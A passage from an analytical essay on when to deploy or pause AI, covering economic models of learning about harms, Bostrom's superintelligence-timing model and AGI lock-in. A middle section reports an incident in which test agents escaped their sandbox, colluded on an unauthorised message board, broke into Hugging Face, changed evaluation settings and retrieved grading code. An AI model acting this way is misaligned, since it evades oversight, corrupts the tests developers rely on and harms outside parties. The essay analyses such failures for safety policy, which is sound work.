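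The case for iterative deployment therefore depends heavily on the unstated assumption that AI can be withdrawn. A planner who thinks there is a 45% chance of harm should adopt AI everywhere if it can be withdrawn, and nowhere if it can't. But irreversibility doesn't always favour waiting. Even if AI can't be withdrawn, a planner who puts the chance of harm at 35% should adopt it in nearly half the economy if they can learn from its use, and nowhere if they can't.

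"Reversible" here means only that the planner can stop further damage, not that it can undo what AI did in the first period. If d is 100 instead of 3, the reversible limit falls to 1.9% and the limit for full irreversible adoption to 0.5%. Being able to withdraw AI still helps, but far less than it would if the first period's damage could be repaired. The public submission that OpenAI's model made is a harmless example of an action that could be stopped but not undone. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it.

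Resilience lowers the damage, d. If preparation reduces it from 3 to 2, full irreversible adoption is justified up to a 34% chance of harm instead of 21%. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice therefore fits the model well, at least for harms that preparation can reduce. Making adoption reversible would raise the limit further in this example, to 49%.

Gans is writing about ordinary harms, such as misinformation, lost jobs and disruption in schools. In the newspaper commentary *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), he recalls that leaded petrol and the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer were both widely used before governments banned them. He recommends small-scale experiments while damage can still be limited, and reforms that would make AI easier to withdraw.

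### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a more cautious conclusion because they assume that people learn about harms as time passes, however little they use the technology. In their model, each of the economy's many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may be prone to a disaster that would make it harmful in every sector using it, and some of those sectors would then be unable to switch back.

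If the technology is disaster-prone, the disaster arrives at a constant rate λ. After t years without a disaster, the odds that the technology is disaster-prone are multiplied by e^(−λt). If the probability starts at 30% and λ is 10% a year, ten years without a disaster lower it to 14%. Waiting therefore provides information, and early adopters risk being stuck with a harmful technology. The best plan is to adopt the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, then speed up adoption later.

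As an example with invented figures, suppose that the new technology produces 25% more than the old one and grows at 2% a year instead of 1%. Suppose also that the discount rate is 5% and that half the sectors using the new technology could not switch back. Even a sector where a disaster would cause damage equal to only the sector's output should wait about three and a half years before switching. After ten years, sectors where the damage would be up to 1.7 times the sector's output should have switched.

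Faster growth in a new technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. The damage grows as the technology becomes more capable, while a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies tend to adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. If a regulator can't set a separate tax for each sector, temporarily banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors may still be worthwhile.

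The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained the value of waiting in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered whether to develop a natural area when development can't be undone. Someone who preserves the area today can still develop it later. If more information is coming, keeping both options open has a value that an ordinary comparison of expected benefits leaves out.

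Under Gans's payoffs, if there is a 30% chance that an irreversible technology is harmful, adopting it fully now is worth 0.19 over the two periods, while waiting one period and adopting it regardless is worth 0.09. But if laboratory tests would reveal a harmful technology half the time, a planner who waits can adopt it only when the tests find nothing, and waiting is then worth 0.36. The tests add 0.27 to the value of waiting, which makes waiting better than adopting now. The planner is risk-neutral, so this result doesn't depend on risk aversion.

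If the chance of harm is the same 30% but there are no laboratory tests, Gans's planner would adopt AI in 59% of the economy, because using AI is then the only way to learn about its harms. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his paper, therefore describes the case for a pause as a case for learning during the pause. Gans is probably right that nobody can learn much about AI's effects on schools or jobs in a laboratory. But many dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, can be tested without a public release, and for those Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption is closer to the truth. Waiting also does harm that their model leaves out, including deaths that better technology might have prevented.

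A regulator can combine the two kinds of learning. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator decide whether to allow a system's immediate release or require testing in a restricted setting. After a test, the regulator would use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. They argue that taxing companies for expected harm would not work as well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each of them believes.

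### Whether no news is good news

Both models assume that a period without visible harm makes harm less likely. This is correct if a harmful system would probably have shown itself. Let s be the chance that it would have done so during a trial. After a trial without incident, the probability of harm falls from μ to

μ(1 − s)/(1 − μs).

If the initial probability that AI is harmful is 30%, a trial that finds no harm lowers it to 4% when the chance of detecting an existing harm, s, is 90%, but only to 28% when s is 10%. In Gans's model, s equals the share of the economy that uses AI, so even a small trial has some chance of revealing harm. But some harms may appear only above a certain scale. If a harm appeared only once 80% of companies relied on the same system, a trial in 59% of the economy would have a downside and reveal nothing about that harm. The lake tests of the cargo ship have the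 same limitation.

A trial with no incidents can even make it more likely that a model is hostile. Suppose that 10% of models are secretly hostile but behave perfectly during testing, and that half of the rest make mistakes that cause a minor incident (these figures are also invented). After a trial with no incidents, the probability that the model is hostile rises from 10% to 18%, because the trial has ruled out half of the other models and none of the hostile ones.

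News of harm also has to reach someone who acts on it. Gans's planner notices a signal and immediately reduces adoption to zero. In a real company, engineers may not connect a strange event with a wider danger, and the people who do may not be able to stop the work.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 tested these assumptions. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, and had turned off some safeguards to see their full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models escaped their sandbox through a previously unknown flaw in a software storage service and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An unreleased OpenAI research model carried out most of these steps, together with a model called GPT-5.6 Sol.

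Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, according to *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026). Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible. The first explanation was that the agents were trying to steal the test's answers.

OpenAI then let outside investigators study the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored, rather than stealing its answers. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) adds that the investigators spent six days on site, and that coordination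 let the agents pursue goals that none could have achieved alone. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a website that explains METR's data, counts at least twenty records in which an agent asked itself whether to take part in the attack or other cheating. In three quoted passages, agents considered warning people, but METR found no evidence that any of them tried.

The agents had already used the storage service to communicate in May, and in early July they compromised it and caused an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several such signs or failed to act on them. Trial and error depends on minor incidents like these, but in this case the more serious incident still followed.

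The incident also shows how a lack of reported problems can mislead. On 20 July, in its post on long-running models, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of its new safeguards since it had restored access several weeks earlier. That may well have been true where the safeguards applied, but it was not evidence about places without them. The break-in happened in a test environment that lacked the protections OpenAI used for its products. According to the technical report, those protections would have recognised the agents' actions as unsafe.

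Some agents also interfered with the tests. OpenAI said that on 19 July five of them ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, November 2026). This comes close to the corruption of training that Christiano's low-stakes condition rules out, because developers use evaluation results to decide what to correct.

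In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi, 2026) calls METR's findings "exactly what has been predicted" by people worried about AI. OpenAI's own report had disappointed him the day before. He thought it included good practical steps but little reflection on the company's decisions and safety culture. Muncaster (2026) reports in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World* that OpenAI called the incident a warning shot.

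### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, announced tighter security for research systems and wider monitoring of models' written reasoning. The post gave a second reason for the changes, early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning. By November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the company had concluded that sandboxes alone could not contain its most capable models, and it was monitoring most uses of its models, including every internal use that involved tools.

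In September, OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The Wall Street Journal also reported that it deceived more and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

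This decision is some of the best evidence for trial and error. Persistence had already caused trouble in the long-running model, and it was one of the lessons in the report on the break-in. When the same trait appeared in a new model, OpenAI found it before release and delayed the release. It could do so only because its tests detected the problem, and the decision doesn't show how many problems the tests miss. People outside the company also can't easily tell how far below the bar the model fell.

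### What survivable accidents can teach

A single accident can disprove a safety claim. After July 2026, nobody could reasonably assume that a standard sandbox would contain a leading model, or that agents separated from each other would stay separated. These lessons also apply to unsurvivable accidents, because an AI system that caused irreversible harm on its own would probably have to escape its developers' control first.

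The recovery is much weaker evidence. A break-out is unsurvivable only if the agents get out and people then fail to stop them. The incident shows that agents can get out, but it is only one observation of whether people can stop them. Even if people stopped 100 break-outs in a row, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of similar ones would succeed. And like the record of life's survival on Earth, a record of accidents can include only those that people survived.

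Later break-outs may also differ from the one in July. The agents in that incident seem to have been seeking information about a test, so they had little reason to resist once the test was over. Equally skilled agents whose goal conflicted with being stopped might have behaved very differently. The incident is therefore better evidence of what such systems can do than of what they would do with other aims.

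The case for learning by deployment is strongest when damage stays limited, faults appear early, and developers are able and willing to withdraw a system. OpenAI now accepts that these conditions may not always hold. In a 2026 policy statement, it supports international methods for deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". Waiting for an accident to trigger that decision would be reasonable only if the accident were certain to be survivable.

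## Waiting for safer superintelligence while people go on dying

About 170,000 people die every day, so delaying a technology that could prevent most deaths could mean losing many people it would have saved. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) weighs those deaths against the risk that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, kills everyone. He finds that people alive today could gain years of life, on average, if superintelligence were launched even with a high risk of killing them all. This conclusion surprised many readers because his earlier work did much to make extinction by AI a serious topic.

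Other writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks the comparison is misleading, because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe, whereas everyone alive today will die if nothing changes. He compares it instead to surgery for severe heart disease. The surgery might kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will probably die within months. Each person reaches the absorbing state of death on either path, and the choice affects only how soon.

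### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He estimates that the average person alive today would live another 40 years without it, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that constant rate, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

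If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

More generally, let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly hazard of death, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of life, before and after a successful launch. The limit is then 1 − q₀m₁/(q₁m₀). The first three rows below are Bostrom's figures, and the other two follow from his formulas.

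| Life after a successful launch | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% |
| 1,400 years, each twice as good as now | 98.6% |
| 60 years | 33% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| 1,400 years, twice as good, discounted at 3% a year | 72% |

The 97% figure therefore depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. At a 3% discount rate, the 1,400 years are worth 33 of today's years and the 40 years are worth 18.

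The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the longer life. If only one person in ten did, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years and the limit would still be 77%, even though the other nine would risk their lives and gain nothing.

### When to launch

A patient can also postpone surgery until surgeons get better at it. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk of a fatal launch starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r as safety research advances. If the launch happens after t years, the average person can expect to live

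E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

more years. The first term counts the years before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that would follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives a simple rule, which is to launch as soon as the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

Each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during each extra year of waiting, but the launch also becomes safer. If safety research is very slow, waiting lowers the risk so little that people should accept a high risk now. They should wait for a low risk if research is very fast, since it will arrive soon. The longest delays are warranted when the speed of research is between these extremes. In the table, a 10% fall is proportional, so a 20% risk falls to 18% in the first year.

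| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's table has 14.3 years instead of 31.4, a misprint that a commenter found by rerunning the model.)

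Discounting the future at 3% a year favors a longer wait before launch, because it reduces the value of the extra years of life that superintelligence could bring. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, discounting raises the best wait from zero to 29 years. The effect can reverse if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, because people who discount the future want the better life sooner.

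Bostrom also allows for people valuing extra years less when they already expect many. For this effect he uses a mild curvature of 0.26, taken from health economics. With the 3% discount rate and life twice as good after the launch, someone facing a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year should then wait 8.4 years and launch at a risk of 21%. At a curvature of 1 or above, his formula would give immediate death a utility of minus infinity, as logarithmic utility does for zero wealth.

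The model's constant death rate of 2.5% a year is too high for the near future. It gives the right average remaining lifespan of 40 years but puts too many deaths in the early years, because most people alive today are young and will die decades from now. With 170,000 deaths a day among some eight billion people, the real rate is about 0.8% a year. Using that rate in the rule lengthens the eight-month wait in the table to about eleven years, or somewhat less allowing for the ageing of today's population. Considerably fewer people would therefore die during a short delay than Bostrom's figures suggest.

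### Fast to the capability, then a short pause

Safety research will probably advance unevenly. Bostrom expects it to speed up once developers have a system capable of AGI, because they can then study that system and use it in the research. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years after that and 2% from then on.

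Under this schedule, the risk falls by nearly half in the first 1.3 years, then by less than a quarter of what is left over the next five. The best pause is 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%. Bostrom's advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is to get to the capability quickly and then pause briefly before wide deployment.

Following the first half of that advice can add a lot of risk. Suppose that AGI would normally take 20 years, that the risk is 50% today, and that safety research lowers it by 5% a year until then. If developers could have AGI at once, their best choice in the model would be to do so and launch 1.3 years later, at a risk of 26%. If they took the full 20 years and then made the best pause, the risk would be about 10%, so launching about two decades sooner adds about 16 percentage points of risk.

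The plan also assumes that all the danger comes at launch, so developers can safely study a dangerous system during the pause. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI had not released the model that did most of the hacking. If a superintelligent system could escape in the same way, the pause would be one of the riskiest periods, and there would be less reason to reach it sooner.

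### One risk for everyone

Bostrom notes that his probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of people who would die. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* replies that this exposes a serious problem, because the simple model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people. Each person has a 3% chance of surviving in both cases, but humanity is certain to continue only in the second.

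Suppose that each of eight billion people faced an independent 97% risk of death. Almost exactly 240 million would survive, because with so many separate risks the result would be very close to the ensemble average. If everyone instead shared a single risk, drawn once, there would be a 97% chance that nobody survived and a 3% chance that all eight billion did. The ensemble average would still be 240 million survivors, but neither possible outcome would be close to it.

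The surgery comparison leaves out that superintelligence could kill everyone at once. Surgery patients face separate risks, and when one dies, the hospital, the patient's children and the rest of the world carry on. A closer comparison would be a single operation on everyone that either succeeded for all of them or killed them all.

The commenter adds that most people would find a plan to kill 97% of humanity horrifying, and that anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should think the gamble even worse. Bostrom replies that he did not mean 97% as an acceptable risk. He says the figure concerns only when a launch raises life expectancy, and that his later models take more into account. He also thinks there may be reasons to treat deliberately killing a random group differently from letting technology advance, and notes that a lottery only 3% survive would leave people very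 unequal.

Much of the horror of the lottery probably does come from the killing, and a shared risk at least treats everyone alike. But the distinction remains even without killing. If an unavoidable disease had to follow one of the two patterns, most people would surely prefer the one that left 240 million survivors. The later models don't include that preference either, because they too count only the life-years of people already alive.

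Evolution may have given people a similar preference. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, suggest that people may accept a higher risk of their own death than humanity should accept of extinction, because survivors can have children to replace the dead. If each animal in a herd has a separate 10% chance of dying each year, the herd can last indefinitely. If the whole herd instead has a 10% chance of dying together each year, it has about a 0.5% chance of lasting 50 years.

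A shared risk also forces everyone to accept the same launch date. Under Bostrom's formula, with a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone with ten years left to live does best if superintelligence is launched in about four months. Someone with 60 years left would prefer to wait almost 13 years. Heart patients can choose different dates for their operations, but launching superintelligence on the older person's best date would expose the younger one to a 48% risk of death.

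Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to people who are worse off would favour an earlier launch, since the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He rejects one argument for a later launch, that people who reach about 70 have had a full life and gain little from living longer. In one study of hospital patients over 80, more than two thirds would give up at most a month of their remaining year for excellent health.

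In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish statistician Olle Häggström objects that nobody has asked the people who would bear the risk. He wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, though not of every person, since that would amount to a ban. He calls Bostrom's silence on the matter shockingly elitist. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that a patient makes the final decision about surgery, but someone can still work out the odds to inform that decision. This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give eight billion people a way to decide, and those who refuse would still be exposed to the risk.

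### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom deliberately takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. He leaves the impersonal view, which also counts possible future generations, for later work.

The blog post *against person affecting views* (2009) tests this kind of view with a world in which everybody becomes sterile, so no more generations follow. Most people are unhappy about it but carry on with their lives. Nobody's life is shorter, so under Bostrom's simple model nothing has been lost. Anyone who thinks this would still be a catastrophe, for reasons beyond the unhappiness of the living, cares about something the model excludes.

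Even a modest concern for future generations greatly changes the results. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of those generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. They would still expect to live another 1,008 years, down from 1,120, and the risk of extinction at launch would be 6% instead of 19%.

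Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would wait longer still, because their only reason to hurry is that something else might destroy humanity first. If h is the yearly hazard of extinction from other causes, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to h/(h + r). Ord's estimate for this century is roughly 17%, and AI accounts for about 10 percentage points of that. The remaining 7% or so is about 0.07% a year. With the same falling risk as before, this person would wait about 32 years and launch at a risk of 0.7%.

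The choice of whom to count changes the launch date by decades, more than most of the refinements in Bostrom's paper do. Bostrom says he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more plausible position. He also thinks it describes real governments better than the impersonal view does, since they spend far more on current citizens than on distant generations. His critics answer that governments do plan for climate change and nuclear waste, and that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist.

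Häggström calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets him argue for speed and then, if challenged, disown the conclusion as the result of an assumption. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, and he fears that the paper will encourage people such as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to press ahead. The charge is a little unfair, because Bostrom states the assumption in the abstract and says that the paper does not support any particular policy. But he ends with practical advice, and he presents surgery as the right comparison without repeating that this holds only on a person-affecting view.

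The model may not represent living people very well either, because many of them want their grandchildren to grow up and humanity to continue. Bostrom considers people's concern for their relatives but thinks it roughly cancels out, because young people who could wait also want their parents to live. Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000.

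### Longer lives without superintelligence

The simple model compares superintelligence with medicine as it is today. If people had a 10% chance of reaching the same 1,400 years through ordinary medical research, their life expectancy without a launch would be 176 years, and the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 87%. A 50% chance would lower that risk to 49%.

Bostrom considers what would happen if mortality fell before the launch. In the scenario with a fast start to safety research and an initial risk of 50%, a drop to the level he expects from superintelligence would lengthen the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 15 if the discount rate were 1.5% instead of 3%. Even before any such drop, if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would harm them less than a ten-year delay does now.

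One commenter complains that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although it is the most obvious alternative to gambling on superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but says it has been slow so far. He hopes that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he counts as another reason to pause late rather than early. That may be right, but it also weakens the surgery comparison, because a patient whose disease might soon become treatable with drugs has a good reason to put off a dangerous operation.

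Other commenters argue that a failed launch could be worse than death, for example if a few powerful people used AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. In Bostrom's model the worst outcome is death, so including such cases would lower the acceptable risk.

### How much wealth is worth the risk

Economists often measure the benefits of AI in consumption instead of years of life. According to Bostrom, the economist Charles Jones took this approach in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), in which a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Jones found that the best length of time depends heavily on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

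A simplified example shows why. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and both the growth and the risk end when the planner turns the AI off. Let c be consumption relative to today's, and let the utility of extinction be zero. One planner has logarithmic utility, 6 + ln c, and a more cautious one has 7 − 1/c. Both start at 6 and value the first extra dollar equally. Each planner runs the AI for the number of years, T, that maximises the chance of survival, e^(−0.01T), times the utility of consumption at that point.

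| Utility | AI runs for | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + ln c | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 7 − 1/c | 4.5 years | 1.6 times today's | 4% |

The cautious planner's utility can never exceed 7, so even unlimited wealth would not justify a single extinction risk above one in seven. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so a large enough fortune for the survivors would justify any risk short of certainty. According to Bostrom, Jones also found that planners would tolerate far more risk if AI lowered mortality as well as raising consumption. People soon have enough luxuries, but extra years give them more time to enjoy what they have. This explains much of the gap between Bostrom's high limits on acceptable risk and the lower limits based on consumption alone.

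Growiec and Prettner ask a similar question about AI that could replace all human labour. They calculate the probability of doom from four probabilities: that such AI arrives, that it takes over the important decisions, that its goals are wrong from the start, and that goals that start out right later go wrong and can't be corrected. Doom requires the first two and either of the last two, so if each has a probability of 50%, the total is 19%. They say Jones treats the development of such AI as a one-off risk, whereas in their account doom can also happen long after a takeover that seemed to go well.

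Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner acting for humanity would pay a lot to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and might prefer to do without this kind of AI if the risk could not be brought to zero. The second conclusion fails only if utility has no upper limit, and even then the planner would pay heavily for safety. They prefer bounded utility because most studies of individual behaviour support it, but they admit that those studies concern how people spread their spending over time or handle ordinary risks. Nobody knows whether the number estimated in those studies also describes how humanity should treat a risk to its existence.

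They also doubt that anything like this planner will make the decision. A few political leaders and company heads will probably make it, and their careers suggest they are unusually willing to take risks.

### How a pause could go wrong

Even if waiting is right in principle, an actual pause might go badly. Bostrom lists over a dozen ways this could happen. If governments pause too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when pausing would help most. An exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes. If hardware kept improving during the pause, AI might advance explosively once the pause ended.

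He is most comfortable with a leading company using up its own lead by pausing, since this requires no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But such leads now last only a few months. An international ban could last longer and would leave fewer places for unsafe work to continue, though enforcing it might require a dangerous amount of surveillance and control. Critics reply that most of his examples are failed pauses, which are evidence only against badly designed pauses. They also expect a real pause to last until there is wide agreement that continuing is safe, not for a fixed number of years.

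If safety research makes progress, the wait recommended under the timing model gets shorter each year. With a risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the recommended wait is 9.4 years, and a year later, with the risk at 45%, it is 8.4. Using the model therefore wouldn't postpone the launch forever, contrary to one commenter's argument that anyone who ran it again next year would get the same advice to wait.

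Bostrom does see another way a delay could become permanent. The people with the power to launch superintelligence may always be fairly young and healthy, so waiting a few more decades suits them. After those decades, others like them would have replaced them, with the same reasons to wait.

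## Whether early choices about AI could become permanent

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that today's choices about AI could affect the very distant future even if they don't end in extinction. Many people expect the effects of such choices to "wash out", because few political decisions last for centuries. Successors repeal laws, empires break up, and each generation drops some of its parents' values. People who expect this are assuming that history is mixing, which means that worlds that began differently become statistically alike.

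### Good institutions, bad institutions and the ways out

As a simplification, suppose the world has either good or bad institutions. In each century, good institutions have a 1% chance of becoming bad, and bad institutions have a 1% chance of becoming good. Compare two copies of this world, one that starts with good institutions and one that starts with bad ones. At first, their chances of having good institutions differ by 100 percentage points. The difference shrinks by 2% each century, so it halves about every 34 centuries. After 300 centuries, the world that started well is only 0.2 percentage points more likely to have good institutions.

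If a world has a chance a per century of moving from a good state to a bad one, and a chance b of moving back, its chance of being in the good state after n centuries is (1 − a − b)ⁿ higher if it started there than if it started in the bad state. Over the whole future, the world that started in the good state has on average 1/(a + b) more good centuries.

| Chance of leaving the good state | Chance of leaving the bad state | Start's influence halves every | Extra good centuries from starting well | Where histories end up |
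|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 34 centuries | 50 | Half the time in each state |
| 1% | 0 | 69 centuries | 100 | Bad |
| 0 | 1% | 69 centuries | 100 | Good |
| 0 | 0 | Never | No limit | Wherever they started |

If only one exit closes, the starting point's influence fades half as fast, but it still fades, because every history ends in the state that has no exit. The starting point matters for ever only if both exits close, as with the drunk man's home and bar. Since closing one exit is enough to settle the destination, someone who wants to shape the distant future may care less about which institutions the world has today than about which exit closes first.

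Exits that have always been open can also close later. If both close one century from now, 98% of the difference between the two starting points becomes permanent, compared with 13% if they close after 100 centuries. The long record of regimes rising and falling is therefore good evidence that history has been mixing, but it doesn't show whether history will keep mixing once people have new technology.

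### What cancels an early success

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney studies attempts to put the world into a better state that will last. Such an attempt is valuable only if the better state does last and the worse one would have lasted too. People easily overlook the second condition, but preventing bad institutions achieves little if good ones would soon have replaced them anyway.

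Tarsney calls any event after which it no longer matters how the world started an exogenous nullifying event. A negative event puts the world in the bad state whatever state it was in before, and a positive event puts it in the good state. If these events happen at a rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened by year t is e^(−rt). In the two-state model, r is roughly the sum of the two exit rates.

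Tarsney's example is an organisation with $1 million to spend. It could fund public health programmes, which would give people about 10,000 more years of healthy life in total, or it could try to reduce the risk of extinction. Tarsney is deliberately pessimistic about how much the second option would achieve. He supposes that all of humanity's work over the next thousand years could raise the chance of surviving that period by only one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

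But if humanity survives, he supposes that it will spread through the galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light, with an average of 300 million people around each star. The population then grows with the cube of time, and the value of the attempt is proportional to

∫ t³e^(−rt) dt = 6/r⁴.

Halving the rate of nullifying events therefore makes trying to reduce extinction risk 16 times as valuable. In the published version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, spending on extinction risk and spending on health programmes are equally valuable when that rate is about 0.000135 a year, or 1.3% a century. If both exits are possible, each at a rate of 1% a century, reducing extinction risk is worth about a fifth as much as the health programmes. If only one is possible, it is worth about three times as much. At a total rate of 0.1% a century, it is worth about 33,000 times as much.

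The estimate is far less sensitive to how much the money reduces the risk. If a million dollars reduced the risk a thousand times as much as Tarsney assumes, the break-even rate would rise only to about 7% a century. Disagreements about the far future are therefore largely disagreements about r, which nobody knows how to measure. Tarsney concludes that the case for focusing on the distant future looks robust for people who maximise expected value, but that it may depend on tiny chances of enormous payoffs.

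Extinction usually counts as the clearest case of a lasting difference. It would be a permanent loss for humanity, but another civilisation might take humanity's place. MacAskill thinks that if people died out and most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe. If these replacements were as good as humanity on average, preventing extinction would be worth perhaps 75% less than it seems.

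AI takeover raises a related problem for people who think only extinction has lasting effects. An AI that killed or disempowered everyone would probably build its own civilisation. Anyone who thinks this would be bad in the long run must think that some civilisations are predictably better than others. MacAskill points out that they can't then easily claim that nobody can say anything useful about whether one human-run future would be better than another.

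### How AI could close the exits

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make a detailed case for permanence in *AGI and Lock-in*, which Forethought quotes and summarises. They say that a feature of the world is locked in at some moment if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. A locked-in society doesn't have to stand still. For example, if the United States or China came to dominate the world, its government might keep changing, but the identity of the winner could still affect everything that followed. (The definition is slightly too broad, because uncertainty also falls when people merely learn about a future that was already settled.)

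In their main mechanism, a dominant power writes a constitution and trains an AGI to understand and enforce it. The power then gives that AGI control of the police and army, or builds every police and military AI to obey the constitution. It stores copies of the original AGI in several places. As the working systems learn and change, the power reloads the original to check that their goals are still the same, as if the US Supreme Court could ask James Madison what he had meant.

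Storing the copies is relatively easy, but they protect much less against a shared cause of loss than against independent losses. Suppose each of five copies has an independent 1% chance of being destroyed in a year, and any lost copies are replaced from the survivors. The chance of losing all five is one in ten billion in a year and about one in 10,000 over a million years. But if a single attack or hidden fault could destroy all five, and had a yearly chance of one in 10,000, the set would last about 10,000 years on average.

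The original AGI also has to be built correctly, because the checks would preserve any subtle mistake its developers made. It would have to judge cases that its developers never imagined, and its good behaviour in tests might not predict how it would handle them. The enforcers also have to withstand revolt. They have an advantage over human soldiers, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, but they would need to find every attempt to build an AI with other loyalties.

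Lock-in doesn't strictly require a single world power. A country could lock in its own constitution and then try to keep its share of global power. Two countries could also build enforcers that obey a treaty between them, if each could examine the other's AI systems well enough to be sure of their goals.

MacAskill adds several mechanisms that could work with or without an AGI-enforced constitution. One is to keep rulers from dying, since death has ended many regimes that nobody could overthrow. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Even with biological immortality, a ruler would live only about 1,400 years on average at the death rate Bostrom assumes after a successful launch of superintelligence. A digital ruler with backups could last far longer, provided it never changed its mind and its copies never turned on one another.

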